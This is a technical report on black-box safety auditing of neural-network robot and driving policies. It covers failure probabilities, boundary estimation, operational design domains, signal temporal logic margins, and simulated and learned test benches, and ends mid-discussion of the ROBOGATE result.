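# Black-box safety auditing of learned robot and driving policies: finding where a system works from its passes and failures alone

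## What a black-box audit is asked to find out

A black-box safety audit is a test of an automated system by someone who cannot look inside it. The auditor sets up conditions, or waits for them to arise, lets the system run, and records whether it did its job. This report covers robots and vehicles controlled by neural networks, which developers train on recorded or simulated experience instead of writing a rule for each situation. Training a large network does not produce a list of the situations it can handle, so whoever buys, insures or licenses the machine has to test it to find out what they are.

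A warehouse might buy a robot arm to lift parcels off a conveyor and set them in crates. The vendor supplies the arm and a manual but doesn't disclose anything about the model, including its weights (the numbers set during training), code and training data. The warehouse wants to know which parcels the arm drops, how often it drops them, and which parcels should go to a human packer instead. A carmaker that buys a driver-assistance system on the same terms has similar questions about how it handles fog, worn lane markings and pedestrians.

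*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) counts a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Engineers can prove properties of a small network from its weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for that, so even a vendor with full access may end up running trials. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition, in which the tester can only pass inputs to the system and observe its outputs. Both the warehouse and *ROVER* (2025), a method for checking robot policies from a regulator's side, work under this restriction.

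### Terms and notation

The arm's *policy* is the learned controller that turns camera images and joint readings into movements. The *operating variables* are the measurable conditions that may affect success, such as parcel mass and surface friction for the arm. A *configuration*, written x, gives each variable a value, such as a mass of 4 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.3. Researchers who test driving systems call this a concrete scenario. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with a logical scenario, which gives only ranges, such as a car speed of 10 to 20 m/s rather than exactly 15 m/s.

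If the warehouse runs the arm twice at the same x, it may succeed once and fail once, because x never lists everything. The parcel lies at a slightly different angle, or the gripper pad has worn. The quantity of interest is therefore the *failure probability* f(x), the share of repeated trials at x that would end in failure. It averages over whatever x leaves out, so a dustier warehouse can have a different f at what looks like the same x. The letter comes from Moss and colleagues, who let f be either a plain pass-or-fail indicator or a probability. (In the survey by Corso and colleagues f is something else, the function that takes disturbances in the environment to the resulting sequence of states.)

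Failure here means any outcome that the auditor has defined as unacceptable beforehand, whatever its cause. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, uses the word only for a component or system that stops behaving as intended because of a fault. Under that regulation, a camera system with no fault that overlooks a pedestrian has a "functional insufficiency", but an auditor would still record a failure.

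The *operating distribution* p(x) describes how often each configuration occurs in actual use. Multiplying it by the failure probability and adding up over all configurations gives the overall failure rate:

F = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx

Some invented figures show how the two functions come apart. Suppose the warehouse sorts its parcels into three kinds.

| Parcel | Share of parcels, p | Failure probability, f | Contribution to F |
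|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard | 95% | 0.2% | 0.19% |
| Light, glossy plastic | 4% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Heavy, glossy plastic | 1% | 60% | 0.60% |
| All | 100% | | 0.83% |

The arm fails on fewer than one parcel in a hundred, but it drops most of the heavy plastic ones, which account for about 72% of its failures. If a new customer raises the share of heavy plastic parcels from 1% to 20%, in place of cardboard ones, F rises to about 12% because p has changed, even though the arm has not.

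The *failure landscape* is f drawn over the whole space of configurations, like a relief map. An auditor who can tolerate a failure probability of τ wants to know the region

R(τ) = {x : f(x) ≤ τ}

and its edge, the *failure boundary*, is the surface on which f(x) = τ. The level has to come with the boundary. At τ = 1% the light plastic parcels belong to the acceptable region, and at τ = 0.5% they do not. Moss and colleagues concentrate their trials where a statistical model of the system predicts a failure probability of 0.5, which makes good sense for a system that always passes or always fails at a given x, since every level then gives the same surface. For the arm it would be far too generous: a parcel that it drops four times in ten would count as being on the good side.

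### The tasks

Corso and colleagues divide the field into three tasks. *Falsification* is the search for any configuration at which the system violates its requirement. The warehouse does this when it hands the arm one awkward parcel after another until it drops one. *Most-likely-failure analysis* looks for the failure with the greatest probability of occurring in practice, because a failure that needs a very unusual parcel matters less than one that is likely to happen soon. The survey writes this as maximising p(x), the probability that configuration x comes up, over the cases that fail. This works because the survey assumes that the disturbances fully determine the outcome. If a configuration can instead fail with a probability between 0 and 1, the rule can give the wrong answer. It would choose cardboard, because cardboard is the most common parcel and the arm does occasionally drop it.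 Maximising f(x)p(x), where f(x) is the probability of failure at x, corrects this and picks out the heavy plastic.

The remaining task is *failure probability estimation*, which means computing F. Moss and colleagues point out that doing this well also accomplishes the other two tasks, because it produces a distribution of failures from which one can take an example or the most likely one. They demonstrated their method on a neural network that detects runways from the air. The two operating variables were the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, and the only output was whether the network had missed the runway.

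The warehouse cannot use any of the three to decide which parcels to keep away from the arm. For that it needs a fourth, *boundary estimation*, which finds the edge of R(τ). A good estimate of F does not guarantee a good boundary, because errors in f hardly affect F for parcels where p is close to zero, and next year's customer may send exactly those parcels. Boundary estimation needs p only as a guide to where accuracy matters most. *ROBOGATE* (2026) takes this approach to robot manipulation. It picks trials adaptively to locate failure boundaries, then fits a risk model simple enough to turn into operating constraints.

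### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

Audit reports tend to slide between statements that differ greatly in strength. For the arm they would be:

1. It fails here. At this x, f(x) > 0.
2. It fails at this rate under this distribution. F is about 0.8% for this warehouse's parcels.
3. It fails at most this often throughout this region. f(x) ≤ 1% for every x in R.
4. It is safe.

One recorded drop is enough to show that the arm fails at some configuration, provided that the auditor has reported the conditions correctly and the trial fairly represented real work. This is because the requirement has the form "a certain bad event never happens", which a single counterexample refutes. Finding how large f is at that configuration takes repeated trials.

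To estimate a failure rate, an auditor needs a sample that resembles actual use and must be able to defend the claim that it does. Failures found by a deliberate search do not give this rate directly. If the auditor noticed the trouble with heavy plastic and ran half the trials on it and half on cardboard, about 30% of all trials would end in a drop, although the true rate is 0.83%. Weighting each trial by how often its configuration occurs in use, relative to how often the auditor chose it, corrects for this. But the correction again requires p, and the resulting estimate is no longer valid once p changes.

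Buyers most want a claim about a whole region, because it still holds when the customers change. If f(x) ≤ 1% everywhere in R, then F is at most 1% for any mix of parcels that stays inside R. This claim is also much harder to support, because it covers every configuration in the region and the auditor has tried only a finite number. The arm might work on all the tested parcels but fail on shrink-wrapped ones of one particular size, where the overhead lamp reflects straight into the camera. Corso and colleagues accept that complete coverage of a black box may take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples. The auditor therefore needs an assumption about the untested configurations, usually about how quickly f can change from one configuration to its neighbours. Without one, the auditor can still draw new trials at random from inside the region and bound the *average* failure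 probability there. That bound is useful, but it limits only the failure rate under the sampling distribution, so the arm could still fail on the shrink-wrapped parcels.

According to the survey, testers deem a system safe if they find no failure after adequate exploration, or if they find that the failure probability F is below an acceptable threshold. That describes practice fairly, but both criteria support weaker claims than "it is safe". The first shows that a search found no failure, and the second shows that an average is below a threshold. Both judgments also depend largely on what counts as "adequate" or "acceptable", which no number of trials can determine.

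Regulators have tried to supply it by comparison with people. The European Commission defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. Applying this definition requires a human baseline and some measure of harm, since failures range from a scraped bumper to a death. UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed global technical regulation, manufacturers must also run a safety management system, document a safety case (the structured argument that the vehicle can do the whole driving task safely) and keep monitoring after deployment. A companion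 regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it stands unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. An outside auditor can contribute only to the trials of the finished vehicle, which are one part of this evidence.

### The declared domain and the measured one

The vendor's manual probably already states the conditions under which the system is meant to work. In driving, these conditions are called the *operational design domain* (ODD), where a system is "specifically designed to function", in the European Commission's wording. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives a simple example of an ODD limited to motorways, with no pedestrians and speeds up to 60 km/h. He treats the ODD as a subset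 of the operational domain, which is everything a vehicle might encounter, and distinguishes it from the ODD specification, the finite list of statements that describes it. He also stresses that an ODD belongs to one particular system and changes whenever that system's sensors or design change.

An ODD is therefore the designer's declaration of intent, whereas the region R(τ) that an audit estimates depends on how the system actually behaves. Some papers use "ODD" for both. For example, *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) recovers an "ODD" from test results. Here the term always means the declaration.

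A system's declared limits and its actual performance can disagree in either direction. If the manual lists parcels up to 10 kg and the arm starts dropping glossy ones at 6 kg, the audit has found a defect in the declaration, which the warehouse can raise with the vendor. If the arm handles 12 kg parcels without trouble, that doesn't show the limit is too low, because the designer may have set it for reasons that a week of trials would not reveal, such as wear on the joints.

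Rules for driver assistance link the manufacturer's declarations more closely to measurement, though the manufacturer still declares first. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible. The manufacturer establishes the "system boundaries" and declares capabilities, such as the highest speed at which the car can avoid a stationary vehicle ahead. A declared capability counts as demonstrated if the system behaves as required in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. This standard is loose when there are few tests. A system with a true failure probability of 20% would still pass at least nine out of ten tests about 38% of the time. If the car cannot detect a boundary itself, the manufacturer must justify to the approval authority why this does not affect safe operation.

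### What an outsider can get at

The strongest claim on the list that an auditor can support depends a good deal on their access, even when they can't see the model.

The warehouse is in the best position because it chooses the inputs. For example, it can put a heavy plastic parcel on the conveyor forty times in a row. It can attempt all four tasks, within its budget and what it can safely arrange.

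A city that hosts a fleet of driverless taxis may only be able to *watch* them, without choosing the conditions they face. The advantage is that the city sees the actual mix of conditions for those streets and months, so it can calculate a failure rate without any correction. Rare conditions are harder to assess. Zhong and colleagues cite a calculation that it would take more than 11 billion miles of driving to show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle is 20% safer than the average human driver. The city also cannot arrange for a child to step out between parked cars in heavy rain, and if that has not happened yet, it has no evidence about how the taxis would respond.

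Or the developer may *hand over logs*. These can cover far more operation than any outsider could stage, and European law requires manufacturers to give the authorities some data on how their systems perform in service. But the developer decided what to record, and the logs may come from an earlier version of the policy, which went to different places and did different things there. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) use the term "audit blind spots" for situations that the policy under audit often reaches but the logs barely cover. If the logs contain nothing about a situation, more logs from the same source will not help. The paper proposes running a limited number of chosen trials in the blind spots and pooling the results with the logs. In tests that included real driving records from Waymo, this estimated performance more accurately than the logs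 alone. The method assumes that the auditor knows how likely the policy is to take each action in each state, which the warehouse does not, but the warehouse can still follow the underlying advice. If the vendor offers a million logged picks from other customers' sites, the warehouse should first look for the kinds of parcel that are missing from them and put those on the conveyor.

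## Choosing the operating variables and defining failure

Before the warehouse can tell which parcels are missing from a vendor's logs, it needs a list of the ways parcels and the places where the arm handles them can differ, and a rule for deciding whether a trial failed. Mistakes here are hard to fix later, because testing cannot reveal a boundary along a variable that nobody recorded.

### Where the variables come from

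Driving has standard lists of operating conditions. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sorts them into scenery (fixed things such as lanes, junctions and road surfaces), environmental conditions (weather, light, airborne particles and data connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself), each with finer subcategories. Users may add their own attributes and must give an objective measurement for every attribute.

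The standard grew out of PAS 1883, a British document that Khastgir (2020) wrote for the standards body BSI under the title *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. The current edition of PAS 1883 is only a guide to applying the ISO standard, according to BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025). The 2020 text still illustrates well how much detail a variable needs. It requires rainfall to be stated in millimetres per hour, with the period and area over which it was averaged, because the rain falling on the car can be much heavier than the average for the surrounding kilometre.

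Shakeri objects to calling such lists "ODD taxonomies" because they describe the conditions any vehicle might meet, not the limits of one system. This suits an auditor, who can use the same list for every vehicle. He also cites expert lists, including one with six main categories from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

None of these standards covers parcels. The warehouse can borrow their top-level categories, which here would be the conveyor and lamps, the light and dust, and the parcels and people, and ask its packers what slips, tears or causes glare. It then has to shorten the list, because every extra variable raises the number of trials needed. The standards offer little help in deciding what to cut, since ISO treats all attributes as equally important.

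The variables' ranges need as much thought as their names. ISO asks for tests inside the declared domain, across its edge and beyond it, so testing only up to the vendor's 10 kg limit is not enough. Limits can also depend on each other. In ISO's example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry conditions but only 40 km/h in rain. Khastgir warns that a checklist with one row per attribute may miss such dependencies.

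### Deriving the conditions from operating data

A log of past operation can supply ranges and dependencies that experts overlook. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, draw a region around recorded conditions automatically. Their method takes records of conditions that belong in the domain and, where they exist, records that somebody has marked as outside it. The user also supplies the resolution of the recording instruments and a budget ε, the share of legitimate conditions that the region may wrongly leave out. The algorithm then runs as follows:

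1. Set aside some of the inside records for calibration. Merge near-identical records among the rest, so that an hour spent standing still does not count as thousands of observations.
2. Centre a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x) on each remaining record. It equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. Records with close neighbours get wide bells, up to √(ln N) times the median gap between neighbours for N records, and isolated records get narrow ones.
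3. Combine the bells into one score, α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)). If two records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 at some configuration, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
4. Check the score at every outside record. If any exceeds a ceiling that the user has chosen, shrink the bell that contributes most to the highest score, and repeat until none does.
5. Score the calibration records and set the threshold so that a share of at most ε falls below it. With 99 records and ε = 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A configuration belongs to the region if it scores at least that much.

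If future legitimate conditions statistically resemble the calibration records, this threshold guarantees that the region excludes each one with probability at most ε. It does not guarantee a limit on how many unsuitable conditions the region includes.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose correct regions they already knew. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system, 385,925 for the horizontal one, and a million test points for each. With ε at 10%, more than 99% of the points the method accepted belonged to the known region, compared with 79% (vertical) and 74% (horizontal) if it had accepted every point. But it found only 59% and 46% of the points in the region, because the recorded flights didn't cover large parts of the domain.

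They also cut a hole in the vertical data by removing the states in which two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other in height and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data, wrongly accepted 55% of the test points in the hole. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had outside records from the hole. On an artificial domain with five variables, however, it accepted 86% of the outside points with a fixed threshold of 0.5, so the calibration in step 5 is essential.

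Christensen and colleagues state that such a region reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It therefore includes dangerous conditions that occurred often and leaves out harmless ones that never occurred. This makes the region a reasonable minimum for the tests to cover, to which the auditor adds conditions from the expert lists. The method also uses only the variables in the log, so it cannot account for a wet floor if nobody recorded whether the floor was wet.

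### Numbers and named categories

Shakeri gives every attribute a data type. Speed is a real number, the presence of a pedestrian is true or false, and road type is a name from a list. A condition such as "greater than motorway" has no meaning unless somebody defines an order for the road types.

This matters when the auditor wants to predict results at untested configurations. If the arm drops 10% of parcels at a friction coefficient of 0.3 and 2% at 0.5, then 6% is a fair first guess for 0.4, provided that the failure probability changes gradually. But nothing lies halfway between cardboard and shrink-wrap, so each material needs its own trials. Four materials under three kinds of lighting make twelve combinations, and the auditor has to estimate how failure probability varies with friction separately for each. Coding cardboard as 1, paper as 2 and shrink-wrap as 3 only hides the problem,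 because a surrogate model (a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the trials already run) would then treat paper as midway between the other two, even though the numbering is arbitrary.

Dividing a measured variable into bands loses information. Khastgir suggests calling anything from 7.6 to 50 mm/h heavy rain. If a car's camera starts to fail at 20 mm/h, the band's failure rate will fall between the rates below and above that threshold, and its exact value will depend on how hard it rained during the tests. Auditors who record the measurement can always group it into bands later.

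Measurements can sometimes replace a category, as when friction and reflectivity are used instead of material. Results for cardboard and plastic could then provide some evidence of how the system would perform on a wrapping that the warehouse has never handled. That evidence could be misleading if the material matters in another way, for example because shrink-wrap tears.

Numerical variables also need a common scale. To judge whether two configurations are close, the auditor must decide how many kilograms are equivalent to a 0.1 change in friction. On a simple two-variable domain, Christensen and colleagues compared kernels of fixed width with kernels scaled to the spacing of the data. They measured overlap as the area shared by the estimated and true regions, divided by the total area the two regions cover. Overlap was 19% to 29% with the fixed widths and 86% to 90% with the scaled ones.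 Performance can also change abruptly along a numerical variable. A gripper that opens to 40 cm will fail on every 41 cm box, however well it handles 39 cm boxes.

### What a missing variable does

Suppose a delivery robot always fails when the floor is wet and never when it is dry, whatever its load and speed. An auditor tests a hundred combinations of load and speed, many times each, without recording whether the floor is wet. Half of the trials at each combination happen to take place on a wet floor. Then at every configuration x,

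f(x) = P(wet at x) × 1 + P(dry at x) × 0 = 0.5

Suppose a robot never fails on a dry floor and always fails on a wet one, and half the trials are on wet floors whatever the values of the other variables. If the auditor doesn't record wetness, the failure rate is 50% everywhere, and the auditor would conclude that the robot is unreliable under all conditions. Adding one true-or-false variable for wetness separates the same trials into a region where every trial passes and a region where every trial fails.

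A missing variable can also put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose a robot fails exactly when the floor is wet, and the cleaners mop in the evening, so the floor is wet in 90% of night trials and 10% of day trials. An auditor who records the light level but not the state of the floor finds 90% failure in the dark and 10% in daylight, and may well recommend running the robot only by day, when it will still fail on any wet floor.

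Mixed results at one configuration suggest that a variable is missing but don't prove it, because some policies choose their actions partly at random. *ROVER* ran one driving policy 100 times under identical settings and got a different course each time. Long runs of the same result are a better clue. If each trial had an independent 50% chance of failing, all ten trials in a set would end the same way in only about one of every 500 sets. Trials that all pass in the morning and all fail in the afternoon therefore suggest that something changed in between.

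The practical remedy is to record more variables than the auditor intends to vary, such as floor condition, temperature, time of day, battery charge and the age of the gripper pads. Khastgir's taxonomy lists "wet road" separately from rainfall, which is sensible because a road stays wet after the rain stops. A variable that the robot's owner cannot measure in use may still explain the failures, even if it cannot serve as an operating limit. ISO accepts that no practical ODD definition covers everything a vehicle will meet, so an auditor should also spread the trials over different days and randomize their order. This keeps an unrecorded variable from varying together with a recorded one, though it cannot recover the boundary in the wet-floor example.

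### Saying what counts as a failure

The simplest definition gives every trial a pass or a fail, but "the arm drops the parcel" is too vague a criterion for failure. It leaves unclear whether the arm fails if the parcel falls 2 cm into the right crate, if the arm holds on to it for five minutes, or if the arm stops and calls for a human. A usable rule might be that the arm must place the parcel in the crate within 20 seconds, without letting go of it more than 5 cm above the bottom. The auditor can then count calls for help separately, since they take time but break nothing.

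A pass-or-fail rule counts a dented box and a broken wrist equally. To distinguish them, the auditor might grade outcomes as damage to packaging, damage to goods, or injury, and estimate the probability of an outcome at least that severe for each grade. Each grade then has its own boundary, and the tolerable level τ can be far lower for injury than for dented boxes. Averaging the grades into one score would hide the difference in severity again, because enough dented boxes could outweigh an injury.

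Many requirements concern the order and duration of events. For example, a robot may be working normally when it passes close to a shelf, but it is probably stuck if it stays there. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a notation for such requirements. STL formulas combine comparisons, such as d ≥ 0.5, where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres. They do this with "and", "or", "not" and the time operators G ("at every moment"), F ("at some moment") and U ("until"), each of which can carry a time window.

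STL also returns a margin, called *robustness*. The margin is positive when the trajectory satisfies the requirement and negative when the trajectory violates it, and its size shows by how much. For example, the margin of d ≥ 0.5 is d − 0.5. The margin of G is the smallest margin in the window, because a single violation breaks the rule, and the margin of F is the largest, because the condition only has to hold once. The margin of "if A then B" is the larger of B's margin and the negative of A's margin.

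One of *ROVER*'s rules requires a robot that comes within half a metre of an obstacle to move away within 50 time steps. With the window cut to two steps, to keep the arithmetic short, it reads

G( d < 0.5 → F[0,2] d ≥ 0.5 )

Here is its margin on an invented trajectory of five steps:

| Step | Distance d (m) | Largest d in this step and the next two | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
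| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.3 |

The smallest value is +0.1, so the robot satisfies the rule with 10 cm to spare. If it had reached only 0.45 m at step 3, the margin at step 1 would be 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 and the trial would fail. The failure probability f(x) is the probability that a trial at x has a negative margin.

The margin depends only on the quantities in the formula. If the robot had come within 1 cm of the obstacle at step 2 instead of 30 cm, the margin would still be +0.1. An auditor who cares about near misses needs a separate rule for them.

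### ROVER: from rules to retraining

*ROVER* bases its audit on these margins. A regulator writes safety rules in ordinary language, translates them into STL, and computes the margin of each recorded run. The regulator can also weight the rules by importance. The designer receives three summaries of the results. The total robustness value (TRV) describes overall performance, the largest robustness value (LRV) is, despite its name, the smallest margin in any run, and the average violation robustness value (AVRV) is the average margin of the failing runs. TRV is defined as a sum, but the published values are evidently averages per run. The designer then changes the training rewards and retrains the policy.

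The experiments used the video game Mario Kart and a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Each percentage is the share of runs that satisfied the given rule.

| Setting | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario Kart | Stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Mario Kart | After leaving the track, return within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Mario Kart | After starting a sharp turn, do not accelerate until it levels out | 87% | 95% |
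| TurtleBot3 | After turning sharply, turn gently within 50 steps and keep that up for 5 | 9% | 36% |
| TurtleBot3 | Reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| TurtleBot3 | After coming within 0.5 m of an obstacle, move away within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

The average gain is 39.5 percentage points. *ROVER*'s abstract gives 43.8, which is consistent with a caption's sharp-turn gain of 53 points rather than the 27 shown in the table beneath it. The abstract also reports a 27% improvement on a physical TurtleBot3, but the section on that robot gives no satisfaction rates and only describes a smoother path.

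The gains do not show how much the regulator's feedback contributed, because the first TurtleBot3 policy was deliberately under-trained, the second had a few hundred more training episodes, and there was no comparison with a policy trained for longer without that feedback. The Mario Kart runs also kept the environment fixed, so each of their percentages describes a single configuration. *ROVER* leaves the choice of test conditions to other methods.

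Severity measures can show changes that pass percentages miss. For the acceleration rule, retraining removed the milder failures and left the severe ones, so the average violation worsened from −1.56 to −2.13 while the worst stayed at −2.14. For the track rule, the margin added nothing to a pass-or-fail verdict. The share of runs obeying the rule rose from 8% to 99%, but the worst violation stayed at −19 and the average was also −19, so every failing run must have scored about the same. This is expected for a named category, since "off the track" has no natural size. Margins from different rules are also not comparable, because one is in kilometres per hour and another in metres. *ROVER* therefore defines "severe" separately for each setting, as below −10 in the game and below −0.5 for the robot.

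*ROVER* lists ambiguity in how human regulators translate rules into formulas as a limitation, and its own track rule illustrates the problem. The written rule is that the car "must stay on the track" and return within 60 steps if it leaves. The formula requires only that, whenever the car is off the track, it touches the track at some point in the next 60 steps. A car that repeatedly spends 60 steps on the grass and then one on the track satisfies the formula, although it is off the track 98% of the time. *ROVER* proposes using language models to standardise the translation, which might make it more consistent but would not settle what the regulator meant. An easier check is to sketch a few short trajectories like this one, ask the regulator which should fail, and compare the answers with the formula's results before running any trials.

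## Choosing a test bench and checking that it can be trusted

Once the failure rules match what the regulator meant, the auditor has to decide where to run the trials. The warehouse could use its own conveyor, which would break some parcels, or a substitute. Every test bench misses some kinds of failure, so this choice limits what the audit can find.

| Bench | Cost per trial | Realism | Repeatability | Failures it can reveal |
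|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | Low, after a long set-up | Approximate physics and graphics | Often imperfect | Those that its physics and graphics can represent |
| Edited camera images | Very low | Real photographs with altered parts | Exact for saved images | Those with a visible cause |
| Learned world model | Low, after training on robot video | Lifelike images, unreliable physics | Varies with random sampling | Large differences between policies, less often small changes in the scene |
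| Laboratory robot | High | Real physics, staged surroundings | The same start can end differently | Those that staff can stage safely |
| Test track | Very high | Real vehicle and road, staged traffic | Weather and timing vary | Dangerous encounters, using dummies |

Simulation allows far more trials than testing on physical robots. *ROBOGATE* ran 10,000 simulated picks in about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor, whereas most studies on physical robots report 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). But *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) notes that building an accurate simulator for a camera-based policy in a new place can take months. For cars, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and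 Shin) describes proving grounds as the closest thing to real use, though very expensive and possibly dangerous.

### Edited camera images

Majumdar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a system called RoboART that predicts how a policy will perform in changed surroundings without moving the robot. It works as follows:

1. Collect images from the start of ordinary episodes, and measure the policy's success rate in ordinary conditions.
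2. Have an image-editing model change one factor, for example by adding a person beside the table. The editor makes four versions of each image, and a second model picks the most faithful one or rejects them all.
3. Feed each image to the policy and read off its *embedding*, the list of numbers into which the network condenses what it sees. The anomaly score is the average distance from this embedding to the nearest few embeddings of ordinary images. Distance here is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.
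4. Set a threshold so that the share of ordinary images scoring above it equals the policy's ordinary failure rate.
5. Predict that the success rate under the change will equal the share of edited images that score below the threshold.

For example, if a policy succeeds 65% of the time and 100 ordinary images were kept back from training, the threshold is the 66th-lowest score, because 101 × 0.65 rounds up to 66. If 90 of 100 edited images score above it, the predicted success rate is 10%. The method doesn't guarantee that the 34 ordinary images above the threshold are the ones on which the policy fails. Step 5 is a guess that the policy tends to fail on images that are strange to it, and only experiments can show how good that guess is.

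Majumdar and colleagues tested it with more than 500 trials on a robot arm that grasped objects from a table. They used two policies, each of which succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions, and made twelve changes to those conditions: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person standing close by, and a different table height. The predicted and measured success rates differed by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. With about 20 trials per condition, chance would produce an average gap of up to about 0.09 even if every prediction were perfect. The first policy's gap is therefore about as small as the experiment could show. The second policy's gap is about twice as large, although Majumdar and colleagues call it roughly within the noise.

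The ranking of the conditions was also useful (rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 means identical order). Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, even though the policy had learned from over 3,000 demonstrations with objects in many positions. A person leaning in made little difference, although that sounds more disruptive. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would matter much more.

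RoboART cannot predict the effect of anything invisible, such as a heavier parcel in the same box. Its image edits change the lighting without moving the shadows. They also alter the overhead and wrist views separately, so the same object may have a different shape in each. RoboART uses only the first image of an episode, taken before the arm could have made a mistake.

A more basic obstacle for the warehouse is that step 3 uses the policy's internal numbers, so RoboART is not strictly a black-box method. The vendor could run it and give the warehouse the predictions. The warehouse could then use its own trials to test the conditions with the worst predicted scores and a few with good ones.

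### Learned world models

A *world model* in robotics is a network that takes a camera image and a robot's action and generates the images that should follow. The policy chooses its next action from the generated image, and repeating this process gives a trial without a robot or a hand-built simulator. According to *GigaWorld-1* (2026), such an evaluator should preserve the ranking of policies, their success rates and their risk profile. Most published tests concentrate on the first two.

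Some test benches agree closely with real robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates, from 20 real and 50 generated trials per policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each evaluated on the same 90 sessions. But the second figure comes from an easier test. The model was given each policy's sequence of actions and only had to predict the outcome, so a mistake in a generated image could not change what the policy did next. An auditor predicting what a policy would do in a new situation has no such sequence to replay.

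Correlation is also a weak test of an evaluator used to support a claim about a failure rate. If three policies succeed 30%, 40% and 50% of the time and the world model gives 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation is 1 even though every estimate is 40 percentage points too high. Overestimates like this are common. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both of the models tested made tasks easier than they were in reality, though with only five real trials per task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) traced the overestimates in its baseline model to videos in which failed grasps turned into completed tasks. The line fitted to that model's results gives an estimate of about 18% for a policy whose true success rate is 10%. *DreamTrue*'s own training method cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator.

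How a test bench is trained and used also matters a good deal. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), the average correlation with real outcomes rose from 0.602 to 0.885 when training included supervision on the scene's state, although the gain was large on two tasks and negligible on another. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that with only two sampling steps, which saves computation, some world models ranked the policy Octo above the policy OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order.

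*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for an audit because it tests whether world models get the *failures* right. It compared seven models with RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. Averaged over tasks, the best model's success rates correlated with the simulator's at 0.597, and the next best model's at 0.260. Repeating the simulator runs gave a correlation of 0.942, so variation between runs does not explain the shortfall. On a block-sorting task in the simulator, one policy failed mostly while grasping the smallest block (66% of trials). In one world model, that figure fell to 6%, and most failures happened while placing a block.

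Zhang and colleagues also chose 60 pairs of nearby conditions between which the policy's success rate in the simulator changed by at least 30 points. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees lowered the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Over all the pairs, 400 of 420 predictions understated the size of the change. A failure landscape drawn from these models would be far too flat, and would show good performance on both sides of a boundary where the policy actually fails on one side. Because the reference was itself a simulator, the experiment doesn't measure how far either is from a real robot. But if a world model cannot reproduce a sharp boundary in a simulator, there is little reason to trust the boundaries it predicts elsewhere.

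### A score of zero and what might explain it

A conventional simulator can also mislead in the opposite direction, making a good policy look useless. *ROBOGATE* describes such a case with GR00T N1.6, a 3-billion-parameter NVIDIA policy that acts on camera images and a written instruction. After further training on demonstrations from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, it completed 97.65% of LIBERO's test tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. The same trained model then failed all 68 industrial tasks in another simulator, Isaac Sim, closing its gripper on nothing each time. Six other models, including GR00T without the extra training, also completed none of the tasks, while a scripted controller completed all of them.

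*ROBOGATE* attributes its result to differences between the two simulators in graphics, contact physics and scene design, and concludes that benchmark scores do not predict readiness for industry. The set-up is worth examining closely because the paper is a preprint by a single author, Azuki Kim of the company AgentAI, and promotes the validation tool used to obtain the result.

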